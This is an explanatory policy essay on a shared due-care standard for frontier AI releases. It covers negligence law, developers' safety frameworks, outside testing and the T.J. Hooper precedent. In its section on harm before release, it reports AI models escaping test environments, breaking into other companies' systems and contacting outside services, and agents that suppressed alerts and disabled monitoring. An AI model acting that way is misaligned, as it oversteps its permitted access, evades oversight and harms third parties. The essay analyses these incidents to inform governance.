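# A shared standard of due care for releasing powerful AI: effects on legal uncertainty and developer behaviour

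## The proposal and the law of negligence in brief

Under the law of negligence, people and companies must pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. The law applies to companies that build the most capable AI models, as it does to drivers and hospitals, but no settled text sets out what reasonable care requires when they release a new model. Some lawyers and policy writers therefore favour a shared written standard of due care (another term for reasonable care), which would describe the tests and safeguards that should come before a release. Supporters expect it to lower the companies' legal risk, give their engineers clear instructions and restrain careless rivals.

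In a hypothetical case, a developer trains a model, spends six weeks testing whether it can help people break into computers, adds a filter against such requests and opens the model to paying customers. A stranger gets around the filter and uses the model to write a program that locks a hospital group's records. Two patients die, and their families sue the developer. Their expert testifies that six weeks was too short, and that the company should have hired outsiders to attack the filter and checked its customers' identities. The developer's expert answers that rivals did no more. A jury will choose between these views years after the release. When the company released the model, its lawyers could not have told its engineers which of those precautions the jury would think reasonable.

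Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) give a more clear-cut example in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, in which a developer releases its system without careful evaluation or effective safeguards and a criminal uses it to build a computer worm. They think it plausible that existing law would make the developer pay damages. Liability is harder to determine when the developer took some precautions, perhaps many.

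The argument for a shared standard runs as a chain:

1. Developers owe the public reasonable care.
2. The content of that care is unclear.
3. An agreed standard would make it clearer.
4. Courts would give that standard weight.
5. Clarity would lower legal risk and direct spending to useful precautions.
6. Developers therefore have reason to agree on a standard, even without regulation.

Each link can fail even if the others hold. A court can rule that a developer owes no duty of care to the victims of a stranger's crime. Companies can agree on a standard too general to help a jury, or on a precise one that the jury finds too lax. A developer that knows exactly what the standard requires may do that much and no more. And a company may want its rivals to follow the standard but prefer not to follow it itself. Some of these failures are more serious than others. If courts ignored the standard,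 it would still give engineers a shared set of instructions, but if developers owed no duty of care at all, they would have no legal reason to write one.

### How unclear reasonable care is

Complaints about unclear liability predate the present wave of lawsuits. *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), from the US government agency NTIA, recorded calls for more clarity from several sides, including Google DeepMind, and left the matter to courts, agencies and legislatures. Fathom, an organisation that promotes outside verification of AI, blames the legal process, in which judges and juries without technical training decide what care was due only after somebody has suffered harm. By then, Fathom expects, the field will have changed so much that companies will learn little from the verdict about their current duties.

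Negligence suits often end without a verdict that could guide developers. In 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed a mother to proceed with a negligence claim against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, over her son's suicide. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan) records that the parties then agreed to settle, so no jury decided what the company should have done. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that most viable claims settle, and that each state has its own tort law (the law of civil wrongs, which includes negligence). So although OpenAI faced over fifty consumer harm suits by September 2026, according to *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), more suits will not necessarily bring more guidance.

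The uncertainty can be overstated. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* says that a developer that does all the standard testing and safety training is unlikely to be liable under present law when someone defeats the safeguards and misuses the model. If so, common practice already serves as a sort of unwritten standard, and the doubt is mostly about what counts as common practice and how quickly it changes. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, Choi (2024) sees some reason to expect consensus, because there are few developers and they use similar methods. But he also notes that long efforts to define reasonable practice for ordinary software have left the factions as divided as before.

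### Frontier models and release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Its generality matters to the law as much as its capability, because it makes harms harder to foresee. The developer of a model that only steers cars can foresee most of the ways it might do harm, but a single frontier model may write software, tutor students and act on a user's behalf online. Legislators usually want criteria that are easier to measure. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, covers general-purpose systems trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOPs (elementary arithmetical operations) and powerful enough to cause a catastrophe.

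Release means making a model available outside the company. Most frontier developers offer a hosted service, in which customers send requests over the internet and the company keeps the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so the company can watch for suspicious use, suspend accounts and fix faults. A developer that publishes the weights for download loses these abilities, and anyone with modest technical skill can remove the safeguards with further training. Developers can therefore take a good part of reasonable care after releasing a hosted model, but they have to take nearly all of it before publishing weights. Ramakrishnan also describes intermediate forms of release, in which trusted researchers or operators of critical infrastructure get fuller or earlier access than the public.

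A developer can act dangerously without releasing a model. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's systems. A standard written only for release would not cover carelessness of that kind, though negligence law does.

### The four elements of negligence

To win, a plaintiff must prove duty, breach, causation and damage, each on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not).

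Duty is the obligation to take care towards the person harmed. Modern courts define it broadly, as a general obligation not to create unreasonable risks to others, and Choi observes that defendants in most cases do not dispute it. OpenAI, however, disputed it in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, telling a federal court that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn (Curley 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It was still seeking dismissal of amended suits in November (Mathur-Ashton 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). Courts have limited duty before, holding that car dealers need not find out whether their customers have valid driving licences. A ruling that there was no duty ends a case before any jury hears about tests and safeguards. A company that expects to win on duty also has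 less to gain from agreeing to a document that defines breach.

Breach is the failure to take reasonable care, and a shared standard would mainly affect this element of negligence. The jury compares the defendant with a reasonably prudent person in the same position. Ignorance of a commonly used technique is no excuse, but the law does not expect a developer to adopt research that practitioners have yet to establish. Courts weigh how likely and how severe the harm was against how burdensome the missing precaution would have been. In the hospital case, the jury would weigh the burden of more testing, including the delay, against the harm that followed and the chance that testing would have exposed the weak filter. Other developers' practices are evidence of reasonable care but do not settle the question.

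To prove breach, plaintiffs need evidence from inside the company and experts who can explain it. Ramakrishnan doubts that they will easily find such experts, since many have worked for the leading developers or depend on them for access. He proposes that when a model has plainly malfunctioned, for instance by encouraging a user to kill himself, courts let a jury infer from the model's behaviour alone that the developer was careless. If courts adopted this rule, a developer that had met every item in a shared standard could still face a jury, with its compliance as part of its defence.

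To prove causation, the families must first show that the deaths would not have happened but for the developer's carelessness. This is hard because the stranger might also have got through a better filter, or used another company's model. The families must then show that the harm was foreseeable. A defendant is usually not liable for a third party's crime that it could not have foreseen. Van der Merwe and colleagues think that the industry's warnings about misuse weaken this defence, but they expect states to differ, as they have already done over the liability of gun manufacturers for mass shootings. As a side effect, a shared standard would weaken the defence further, because developers that had agreed to test every model for help with computer intrusion could not easily claim that they had not foreseen intrusion.

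Damage is the injury itself, typically bodily harm or property damage. Courts often refuse claims for purely financial loss and restrict claims for emotional distress. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a negligently built AI sales agent that defrauds a consumer, who may have no negligence claim against anyone under existing doctrine. A developer that releases a dangerous model is not liable in negligence if the model causes no damage, so negligence law puts pressure on careless developers only through the prospect of harm that someone can prove.

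### Strict liability and the word "standard"

Under strict liability, the plaintiff does not have to prove breach. Defendants pay for the harm they cause, however careful they were. This rule applies to people who keep wild animals or store explosives in populated areas. Courts also apply it to other activities they consider abnormally dangerous, but they seldom add new ones. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Ryan Calo predicts that courts will not add AI development under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. Ramakrishnan concludes that ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to developers today.

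Product liability, which mixes strict rules with tests much like negligence, may also apply, but no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, reported that OpenAI has argued that ChatGPT is not a product. A European Union directive due to apply from December 2026 will make it easier to claim compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software.

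The distinction between negligence and strict liability is crucial for a shared standard because, under strict liability, meeting the standard would make harm rarer but would be no defence once harm occurred. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes the objection that, for a technology with so many uses, any liability regime would probably amount to strict liability in practice. This seems overstated, because even if almost every misuse is foreseeable in some sense, the plaintiff in a negligence case still has to prove that the developer's precautions were unreasonable. The objection is stronger when nobody knows what precautions are reasonable, but a shared standard should reduce that uncertainty.

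The word "standard" has several meanings in this debate. A legal standard of care is the level of care against which a court measures a defendant's conduct, and it binds companies whether or not they agreed to it. A technical standard is a document in which engineers, an industry body or a public agency set out methods and requirements, and following it is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it compulsory. A technical standard can be too loose to guide anyone. Choi's example is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US federal agency, which lists principles such as safety and fairness but leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to human judgement.

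A developer can fully comply with its own safety policy and still be negligent if the policy requires too little. Frontier developers publish these policies, called safety frameworks, which state what dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. A California statute requires large developers to publish one. The legislature's findings in the statute mention "due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks but do not specify what it involves.

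In effect, the proposal uses a technical standard to specify what the legal standard requires. Choi expects compliance to be persuasive but not conclusive evidence of reasonable care. California has enacted a similar rule for audits in a law the governor signed on 9 September 2026. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit against a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a suit over harm from an AI system.

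### Who should write it

Dean Ball, a policy writer, is close to the view that developers should write the standard. One reader of his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, understands him to mean that voluntary compliance with industry standards would give a company an effective safe harbour from liability. Ramakrishnan wants the state to impose a legal duty on developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and wants independent parties, public or private, to have the power to check that they do. Tsalidis (2026) argues in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* that care is the wrong test for the largest harms, and that the developer of a frontier model that causes a catastrophe should pay regardless of the precautions it took.

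## What a standard for release would have to cover

The standard would have to settle the points on which the two experts in the hospital case disagreed. If it required only "adequate testing", both could give the same evidence again. It would have to set specific requirements for tests, thresholds, safeguards, security, outside checks, access, monitoring, incidents, withdrawal and records.

A standard could build on the safety frameworks that each large developer already has, which deal with some of these steps. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, describes such frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. The two oldest are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*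 (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising its framework, so the present version may soon be replaced.

### Tests and thresholds

A developer first has to decide which dangers to test for. According to The Decoder, under the 2025 framework OpenAI counts a capability as a relevant risk only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, novel and irreversible. Engineers need harms they can measure, but negligence law has no such requirement. The frameworks also focus on catastrophes, and Anthropic addresses other harms through its usage rules and other research. The fifty-odd consumer suits against OpenAI concern harm to individuals, so a standard assembled from the frameworks would be of little use in the cases that juries are likely to hear first.

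The effort behind each test matters as much as the choice of test. A model often does better when it can make several attempts or reason step by step, so a tester who doesn't allow this will underrate it. Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its early evaluations lacked such basic techniques. Its first policy set the effort at 1% of computing power, but in 2024 the company replaced that figure with a general requirement to match what a determined adversary would do. The new requirement is closer to the real concern but harder to check.

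A standard would also have to define when a test result counts as dangerous. Most thresholds are described in words. Anthropic's lowest threshold for weapons, for example, is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. No test measures this directly, so testers give the model exam questions and laboratory planning tasks, and somebody has to judge what the scores imply about a real attacker. Anthropic has had trouble even describing its threshold for automated research. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of an earlier version of that threshold, but admitted that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. It clarified the definition in April and revised it again in July, conceding that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

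A threshold also needs a rule for cases where a company is unsure whether its model has crossed it. OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached "Critical", the top level of its scale for cyber capability. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it concluded that Astra had reached that level. A duty to add safeguards that starts when a company can no longer rule out the danger would have applied to OpenAI 25 days earlier than one that starts at confirmation. The gap could be much longer between companies with different testing budgets, and a duty that starts only at confirmation would favour the company that tests less.

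### Safeguards and the security of the weights

The developer in the hospital case had a filter, so a rule requiring one would not have helped the families. They need a rule about how well the filter should have worked. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on an online forum, argues that OpenAI's sections on safeguards commit the company to little because they generally do not state what level of assurance it must reach. OpenAI writes reports on its safeguards as well as on capabilities, and The Decoder describes both as the basis for approving a release, but a safeguards report can be thorough even if the filter it documents is weak.

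Anthropic recommends that a developer make "a strong case" that users cannot reliably and lastingly get around the safeguards. Its own measures include filters that screen requests and answers, checks on trusted users, and rewards for outsiders who find a way through. Its plans for more capable models include something closer to a measurement, as the company wants its own attackers to become better at defeating the safeguards than all the participants in its public reward programme combined. A shared standard could similarly require that a paid team of a stated size fail to defeat the filter within a stated number of hours. This test would be crude, but a jury could tell whether the developer had met it.

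The same part of the standard should cover the security of the weights, because a thief who copies them escapes every safeguard on the hosted service. The standard has to specify which thieves developers must guard against, since protection against an opportunist costs far less than protection against a state intelligence service. Anthropic recommends precautions against opportunistic theft for its lowest weapons threshold, and roughly level four on a five-level scale from RAND, an American research institute, for its two most demanding capability thresholds. It addresses these recommendations to the whole industry and declines to promise that it will meet them alone. In May 2025 it also excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its security standard at the time had to withstand, reasoning that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger at that level came from users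 who got around the safeguards.

The standard would need a different rule for developers that publish their models' weights. The safeguards on these models are so easy to remove that the only informative test is of the model without them, and the standard would have to require that version to be safe enough to publish.

### Outside testing and how long it should take

A minimum testing period might settle whether a developer tested a model for long enough, which is at issue in Florida's suit against OpenAI. According to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, the state alleges that GPT-4o, released in May 2024, needed months of testing but got a one-week evaluation because the company wanted to launch a day before Google. Whether OpenAI met a minimum of, say, thirty days would be a simple question of fact, but the parties now have to argue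 over what a reasonable company would have thought necessary.

The length of the testing period means little unless the standard also specifies what testers receive. Testers may learn less from a month with an early version of the model, using the same interface as the public, than from a week with the final version and its safeguards switched off. The testing period would also have to restart if the developer changed the model substantially during the test.

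OpenAI's pilot scheme for outside assessors, announced in November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, is an unusually detailed example of access terms. The four participants are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors may see material including source code, training data, monitoring systems and unreleased models if their work requires it. The commentator thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo is to have six people working inside the company for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports but may not remove a finding because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

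thezvi welcomes the scheme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, which reproduces a report by the broadcaster NPR, quotes the researcher Sydney Von Arx, who objects that the assessors have narrow remits and cannot read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for assessments of this kind. That is a fair defence, and also a good reason to write one.

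Four months is too long to wait before every release if a company releases several models a year. It would be more practical to separate a short test of each release candidate from a longer examination of the company's methods. Anthropic already divides its reporting in a similar way. It publishes a general risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already covered. However, it is automatically required to get outside review of the risk report only when both a model crosses the threshold for automated research and the public version of the report leaves out information that an outside researcher would consider important. The trust that helps oversee the company can ask for a review at other times.

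Anthropic's rules for choosing reviewers would transfer easily to a shared standard. The reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic, its reviewers must not be close to anyone who works there, and it should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for its income. Few people are qualified, so the last condition may be hard to meet.

### After the release

Staged access lets a developer learn from a small group of users before it releases a model more widely. OpenAI offers vetted security specialists stronger cyber capabilities through a programme called Daybreak, and a similar programme called Rosalind serves life scientists. A standard would have to say who qualifies for early access and what the developer must have learned before it opens the model further. Without the second rule, a company could run a limited release for a month and then expand access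 without examining the results.

The main questions about monitoring are how much use to watch and how quickly to act. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes the company's practice from training to release. According to a summary by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*, OpenAI monitors its frontier models in nearly all uses, inside and outside the company, and after release it searches across accounts for users involved in cyber attacks, biological misuse or copying of the model. Such searches can catch someone who spreads a harmful project over several accounts, each of which seems innocent. However, Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring system at about 20%. A jury weighing burden against risk would want that figure, and a smaller developer might use it to argue that the same precaution was unreasonable for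 a weaker model.

Rules on incident reporting have to cover near misses, or companies will learn only from failures that cause harm. OpenAI investigates every safeguard failure, even if no one was harmed, and any employee can propose an incident for publication. If staff disagree, an internal safety group decides. The company publishes where possible and appropriate, which leaves it a good deal of discretion. A shared standard could specify who receives incident reports and set a deadline for submitting them, as some state disclosure laws do.

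Withdrawing a model after release gets much less attention. Anthropic's policy names no finding that would oblige the company to take a released model off the market. It is hard to write a rule for this decision because hospitals and banks may already depend on the model, and shutting it down suddenly could also cause harm. Still, a standard could at least require the developer to be able to withdraw the model, have someone on duty with the authority to do it, and warn customers in advance that the model may be withdrawn, although none of this works once the weights have been published.

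The last item is records. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that thorough safety documentation reduces a responsible developer's exposure to liability and makes oversight possible. The claim about liability is less certain than the one about oversight. When California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, he cited the company's published report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Good records help a developer that acted on them, but if it found a problem and released the model anyway, they give the plaintiff strong evidence, so lawyers may advise engineers to write less down. A standard that required the same records from every developer would reduce this temptation.

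### The frameworks compared

The published frameworks have a similar outline. METR, one of the four assessors, compared twelve companies' policies in 2025 and found that they typically set capability thresholds and tie safeguards and security measures to them. The frameworks differ more on which capabilities count and what a company must do when it reaches a threshold.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" for weapons, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 covers only cyber attacks and chemical and biological weapons, and its test is whether the model would uniquely enable a listed catastrophe. xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 relies more on numbers. One of its criteria for release is that the system answer fewer than one in twenty requests from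 a restricted set.

The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a chapter on safety and security for models with "systemic risk". Kierans and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act presumes such risk when a model's training used more than 10²⁵ operations. That threshold is a tenth of the figure in the Future of Life Institute's model bill. Companies choose whether to sign the code, but the duties in the Act bind them either way. Signatories may rely on the code to show that they meet those duties, while other companies must do so by other means. Signing does not protect a company from a claim for damages. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

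| Text | Dangers covered | How it expresses the threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons (two levels); misaligned systems in high-stakes settings; automated research | In words; the company argues whether a model has reached it | Planned safeguards; a stricter recommendation for the whole industry |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical; cyber; AI self-improvement | In words, at two levels (High and Critical) | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too |
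| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Weapons; cyber; manipulation; AI research; early work on misalignment | In words, with tests meant to give early warning | Internal review of a written safety case; matching security for weights |
| Meta, February 2025 | Cyber; chemical and biological | By outcome: would the model uniquely enable a listed catastrophe? | High: no release. Critical: development stops |
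| xAI, August 2025 | Weapons and cyber misuse; loss of control | Partly in scores on named tests | Scores serve as criteria for release |
| EU code, July 2025 | Weapons; loss of control; cyber; manipulation | The developer defines its own measurable tiers | No release unless the risk is acceptable; a report to the EU's AI Office |

The code is the most specific of these texts on procedure. It suggests at least twenty working days for most evaluations, sets deadlines of two to fifteen days for first reports of serious incidents, depending on the harm, and has developers keep their documentation for ten years. But it leaves the developer to make the first decision on the central question of how much risk is acceptable. Companies that wanted a shared standard could adopt the code's deadlines almost unchanged, but they would still have to negotiate the risk thresholds.

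Some frameworks also depend on what rivals do. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*, a newsletter article, describes a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In 2026, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and it now promises to delay only in certain competitive situations, such as when it has a significant lead. These conditions are understandable as business policy but awkward as part of a definition of reasonable care, because the same release would be careless one month and acceptable the next, even though the danger it posed had not changed.

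A company may also describe its safety practices in more than one document. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework explaining how its practices fit California's law and the EU code, while keeping the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation. Anthropic also addresses legal requirements in separate documents. A jury could therefore see two descriptions of careful conduct from the same defendant.

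### One test result under two frameworks

Suppose a new model, in testing, finds previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and builds working attacks on them without human guidance. This is close to OpenAI's definition of Critical cyber capability. Under OpenAI's framework, the company would then need stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI treated Astra this way and did not regard the Critical designation as a ban on release.

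Anthropic's policy has four capability thresholds, and none is for cyber. The cyber test result is little help in judging a model's ability to assist with chemical or biological weapons or to automate research. It is relevant to the threshold for misaligned systems, since a model that can break into computers is better equipped for sabotage. But that threshold also depends on how heavily people rely on the system and how much access it has. If the model is significantly more capable than its predecessors, Anthropic must publish an analysis of its risks when releasing it. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy then decide what to do, and the test result alone does not require them to adopt a particular safeguard.

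So the two frameworks could lead to different release decisions. In practice the decisions might be the same, because Anthropic says it can still pause whenever it thinks fit, and it has usage rules outside the policy. But an engineer asking for another month could point to a written rule at only one of the companies, and would have to persuade somebody at the other.

The question would be different under the other frameworks. Meta's test is whether the model *uniquely* enables a catastrophe, so the answer might change once a rival had released an equally capable model. xAI's numerical criterion measures how often the finished system complies with forbidden requests, so a very capable model with a good filter could pass. All of these are defensible ways to think about risk, so a plaintiff's expert could choose a test the defendant failed and the defendant's expert could choose one the defendant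 passed, which is roughly the situation a shared standard is supposed to end.

### Precise rules and broad duties

Precise rules, the obvious remedy, could expose developers to negligence claims over lapses that add little danger. Anthropic's first policy required a round of evaluations every three months, with a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in the scale of training. After a year, the company reported that it had finished one round three days late, had changed some tests without changing the policy, and could not say with confidence whether its tests provided the sixfold margin. It judged that none of these lapses had made its models noticeably more dangerous, and that the delay had produced better evaluations. It extended the interval to six months and dropped the margin. If these rules had been part of an industry standard, a plaintiff could have presented all of this as a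 failure to take the care that the industry itself had defined.

Fixed lists of tests go out of date even faster. Suppose a standard lists forty computer-intrusion exercises and classes a model as dangerous if it solves at least thirty. In January the best model solves twelve, so the list usefully shows that it is still some way below the threshold. By July the best model solves thirty-eight, and by autumn several models solve all forty. The rule now classes every new model as dangerous and cannot distinguish one that barely manages the exercises from one that could do far harder things. Developers will either apply the heaviest safeguards to every model or, more probably, start to treat the result as a formality, while still being able to say truthfully that they complied because they ran all forty tests.

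Saturation is less damaging if the standard treats a test as a way to rule danger out. If a serious effort cannot get a model to do easy exercises, the model probably cannot carry out a difficult attack. Once it can do them, the developer needs another argument for safety, based on harder tests or strong safeguards. Anthropic has moved in this direction. Since 2024 it has asked for a positive case that a model is far enough from a threshold. Its reasons are that predefined tests may miss new risks or exaggerate old ones, and that its best tests change too often for its board to approve them in advance. It has also dropped fixed lists of safeguards for future models because it considers them too rigid.

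Broad duties of this kind do not go out of date, but they leave the uncertainty where it was. A jury deciding whether a developer made a "strong argument" for safety is not much better off than one deciding whether the developer took reasonable care. Anthropic observes that developers may differ greatly over what counts as good risk assessment, and concludes that third parties should probably decide which arguments are adequate. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same dilemma for governments, which may entrench ineffective policies by acting early or leave the public exposed by waiting. It treats the amount of detail in the frameworks as one of the choices that California still has to make.

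A sensible compromise would fix the procedures and let the tests change as the science develops. The number of days for outside testing, the access testers get, the person who signs the decision and the deadline for reporting an incident can stay the same for years. The tests could go in a dated annex, and a court could judge a developer by the version in force on the day of release. The annex would need frequent revision. Anthropic issued five versions of its own policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, without needing other companies to agree. A committee of rivals would take longer to make revisions, and a member whose new model was about to fail a test would have a reason to delay them further.

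### Harm before release

All of these steps lead up to a release or follow one, so none of them would have covered the OpenAI break-in of July 2026. OpenAI was evaluating its models' cyber capabilities in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The models got past the controls and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to 日本時事新聞, the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

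The July break-in was one of several such incidents. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had also reached outside systems while under test. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot, although it should have had no connection to the internet. Monitoring detected this within fifteen minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the agent kept working for two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. The company then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It has since built a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Because OpenAI was slow to decide to stop the agent even after detecting the problem quickly, a rule about monitoring needs a time limit for the decision as well as for detection.

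California's suit concerns this earlier stage. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the attorney general accuses OpenAI of failing to secure and monitor its testing, and calls the July attack one of 80 known incidents. The claims are for public nuisance and unfair competition, not negligence, and no court has ruled on them. OpenAI says the state has singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Even if that is true, it is a weak reason to leave the problem out of a shared standard.

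Kierans and colleagues argued in 2025 that the risk begins in development, because a model can escape control or be stolen before anyone outside the company has used it. They also cite the concern that companies may use their best systems internally for long periods, with wide permissions and out of regulators' sight. OpenAI's document of November 2026 partly addresses these concerns by dividing a model's life into research, internal use and release, and requiring a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust a model's training to prevent harm. Before internal use, OpenAI tests how the model behaves and how easily staff can monitor it, because the model will then be able to reach the internet, staff messages and the company's source code.

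Anthropic's policy has a separate rule for models in internal use. The company must publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that such a model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed. This gives the public useful information, but the model may have been in use for weeks by then. To prevent harm at this stage, a shared standard would have to require a check before internal use begins.

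A release standard would also need rules for how tests are run. The July break-in happened during a cyber evaluation, the kind of test that a standard would require more of. Testers often remove the safeguards that would restrain a model in public use so that they can find out what it can do. A longer test period gives them more time to discover a danger, but it also keeps a capable model in its most dangerous condition for longer. A standard that raised the minimum test period from one week to six would have to specify, in the same clause, how the developer must contain the model during that time.

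## How courts use industry practice to judge care

Suppose the large developers had signed a standard before the hospital case, and it required thirty days of outside testing for any model with strong hacking skills. The developer in that case tested its model for six weeks but used only its own staff. Showing the jury the standard would not be enough for the families' lawyers to win. They would have to introduce it as evidence, which happens in stages.

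If the judge accepts that the developer owed the families a duty of care, each side can demand the other's documents and question its staff under oath, so the families can establish that no outsider tested the model. Their expert then explains what the standard requires, how many developers follow it and where the defendant fell short. The developer's expert may reply that the drafters wrote the standard for a different kind of model, or that the company's own testing was just as good. The judge tells the jurors that industry practice is evidence of reasonable care but does not bind them, and they weigh it with the other evidence.

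In law, custom means what companies in a trade actually do, so it matters how many developers follow the standard. If five companies sign it and only one obeys, the families' expert can still present the document as a description of good practice, but the developer's expert can truthfully answer that almost nobody works that way.

Breaking an industry standard usually hurts a defendant more than meeting it helps. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts generally treat a failure to follow safety standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence. If the developer skipped the outside testing, the jury learns that the precaution was practicable and that rivals thought it worth the cost. Proof that the developer did the testing shows only that it was as careful as its rivals, who may all have been careless. Compliance still helps the developer, because the families must then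 persuade the jury that the whole industry did too little. But a company deciding whether to sign has to consider that the standard will help plaintiffs whenever the company's engineers miss a step.

Breach of a statute can count for even more. If a defendant broke a law meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, many courts treat the breach as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence. Lawyers call the conclusive version negligence per se, and Choi gives traffic laws as the standard example. Complying with a statute does not usually protect a defendant from liability unless the legislature has created a safe harbour.

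The statute must also have been written to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The California and New York laws on safety frameworks are mainly about catastrophes, so the hospital families would struggle to argue that legislators meant them to prevent two deaths from an attack on one hospital group. The families would have a better chance with an industry standard, which they could use as evidence without proving what any legislature intended.

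### The tugs without radios

American lawyers usually trace the rule that following custom is not a complete defence to a case about two tugs that missed a weather forecast. According to the trial judge's opinion, *The T.J. Hooper* (Coxe, 1931), the tugs T.J. Hooper and Montrose left Hampton Roads, Virginia, for the north on 7 March 1928, each towing three barges of coal. Four other tugs left the same afternoon with similar tows. The next day a naval station at Arlington broadcast forecasts of rising easterly winds, and those four tugs took shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater. Three of their masters testified that they had received the forecasts by radio, although one admitted that seeing two other tugs go in had also influenced him.

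The tugs Hooper and Montrose passed the breakwater around midnight in fair weather. By noon they were in a gale near Atlantic City, too far north to turn back safely. The last barge in each tow began to leak, and both barges sank the next day after the tugs had rescued their crews.

Coxe found that the two masters had read the sky and the barometer sensibly, so the negligence claim against the tugs depended on their radios. The Hooper's set belonged to its master and was practically useless before the voyage began. The Montrose had a home-made set that was little better. Causation was unusually easy to prove because both masters admitted that the forecasts would probably have changed their plans. The master of the Montrose said that he "certainly would have gone into Breakwater".

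No statute required tugs of this kind to carry a radio, so Coxe relied on custom. One master had testified that 90% of coastwise tugs had radios, and Coxe concluded that their use was almost universal, even though many of the radios belonged to the masters personally. He therefore held that the tugs' owner had a duty to supply working radios.

The owner appealed. In *The T. J. Hooper*, Hand (1932) wrote for a three-judge court that agreed with Coxe that the barges were unseaworthy, chiefly because their pumps had failed. The court also upheld the tugs' liability, but for a different reason (abridged in Whitney, *The T.J. Hooper*). Hand found no general custom of equipping tugs with radios. Only one line did so, and the others left it to their crews. He wrote that what is commonly done is usually reasonable, but that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Courts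 must in the end decide what care requires, and some precautions are so important that omitting them is inexcusable even if everyone does it. Hand noted that a suitable radio was cheap, fairly reliable if maintained, and a great protection to the barges.

Hand did not need to go that far to decide the case. Some owners had radios and others did not, so he could say that the first group was right and the second too slack. This narrower reasoning is more relevant to AI developers, whose practices differ similarly. A plaintiff may not have to prove that the whole industry is careless if one or two developers already take the precaution that the defendant left out. A cautious company can therefore raise the level of care that courts expect of its rivals, even without their agreement.

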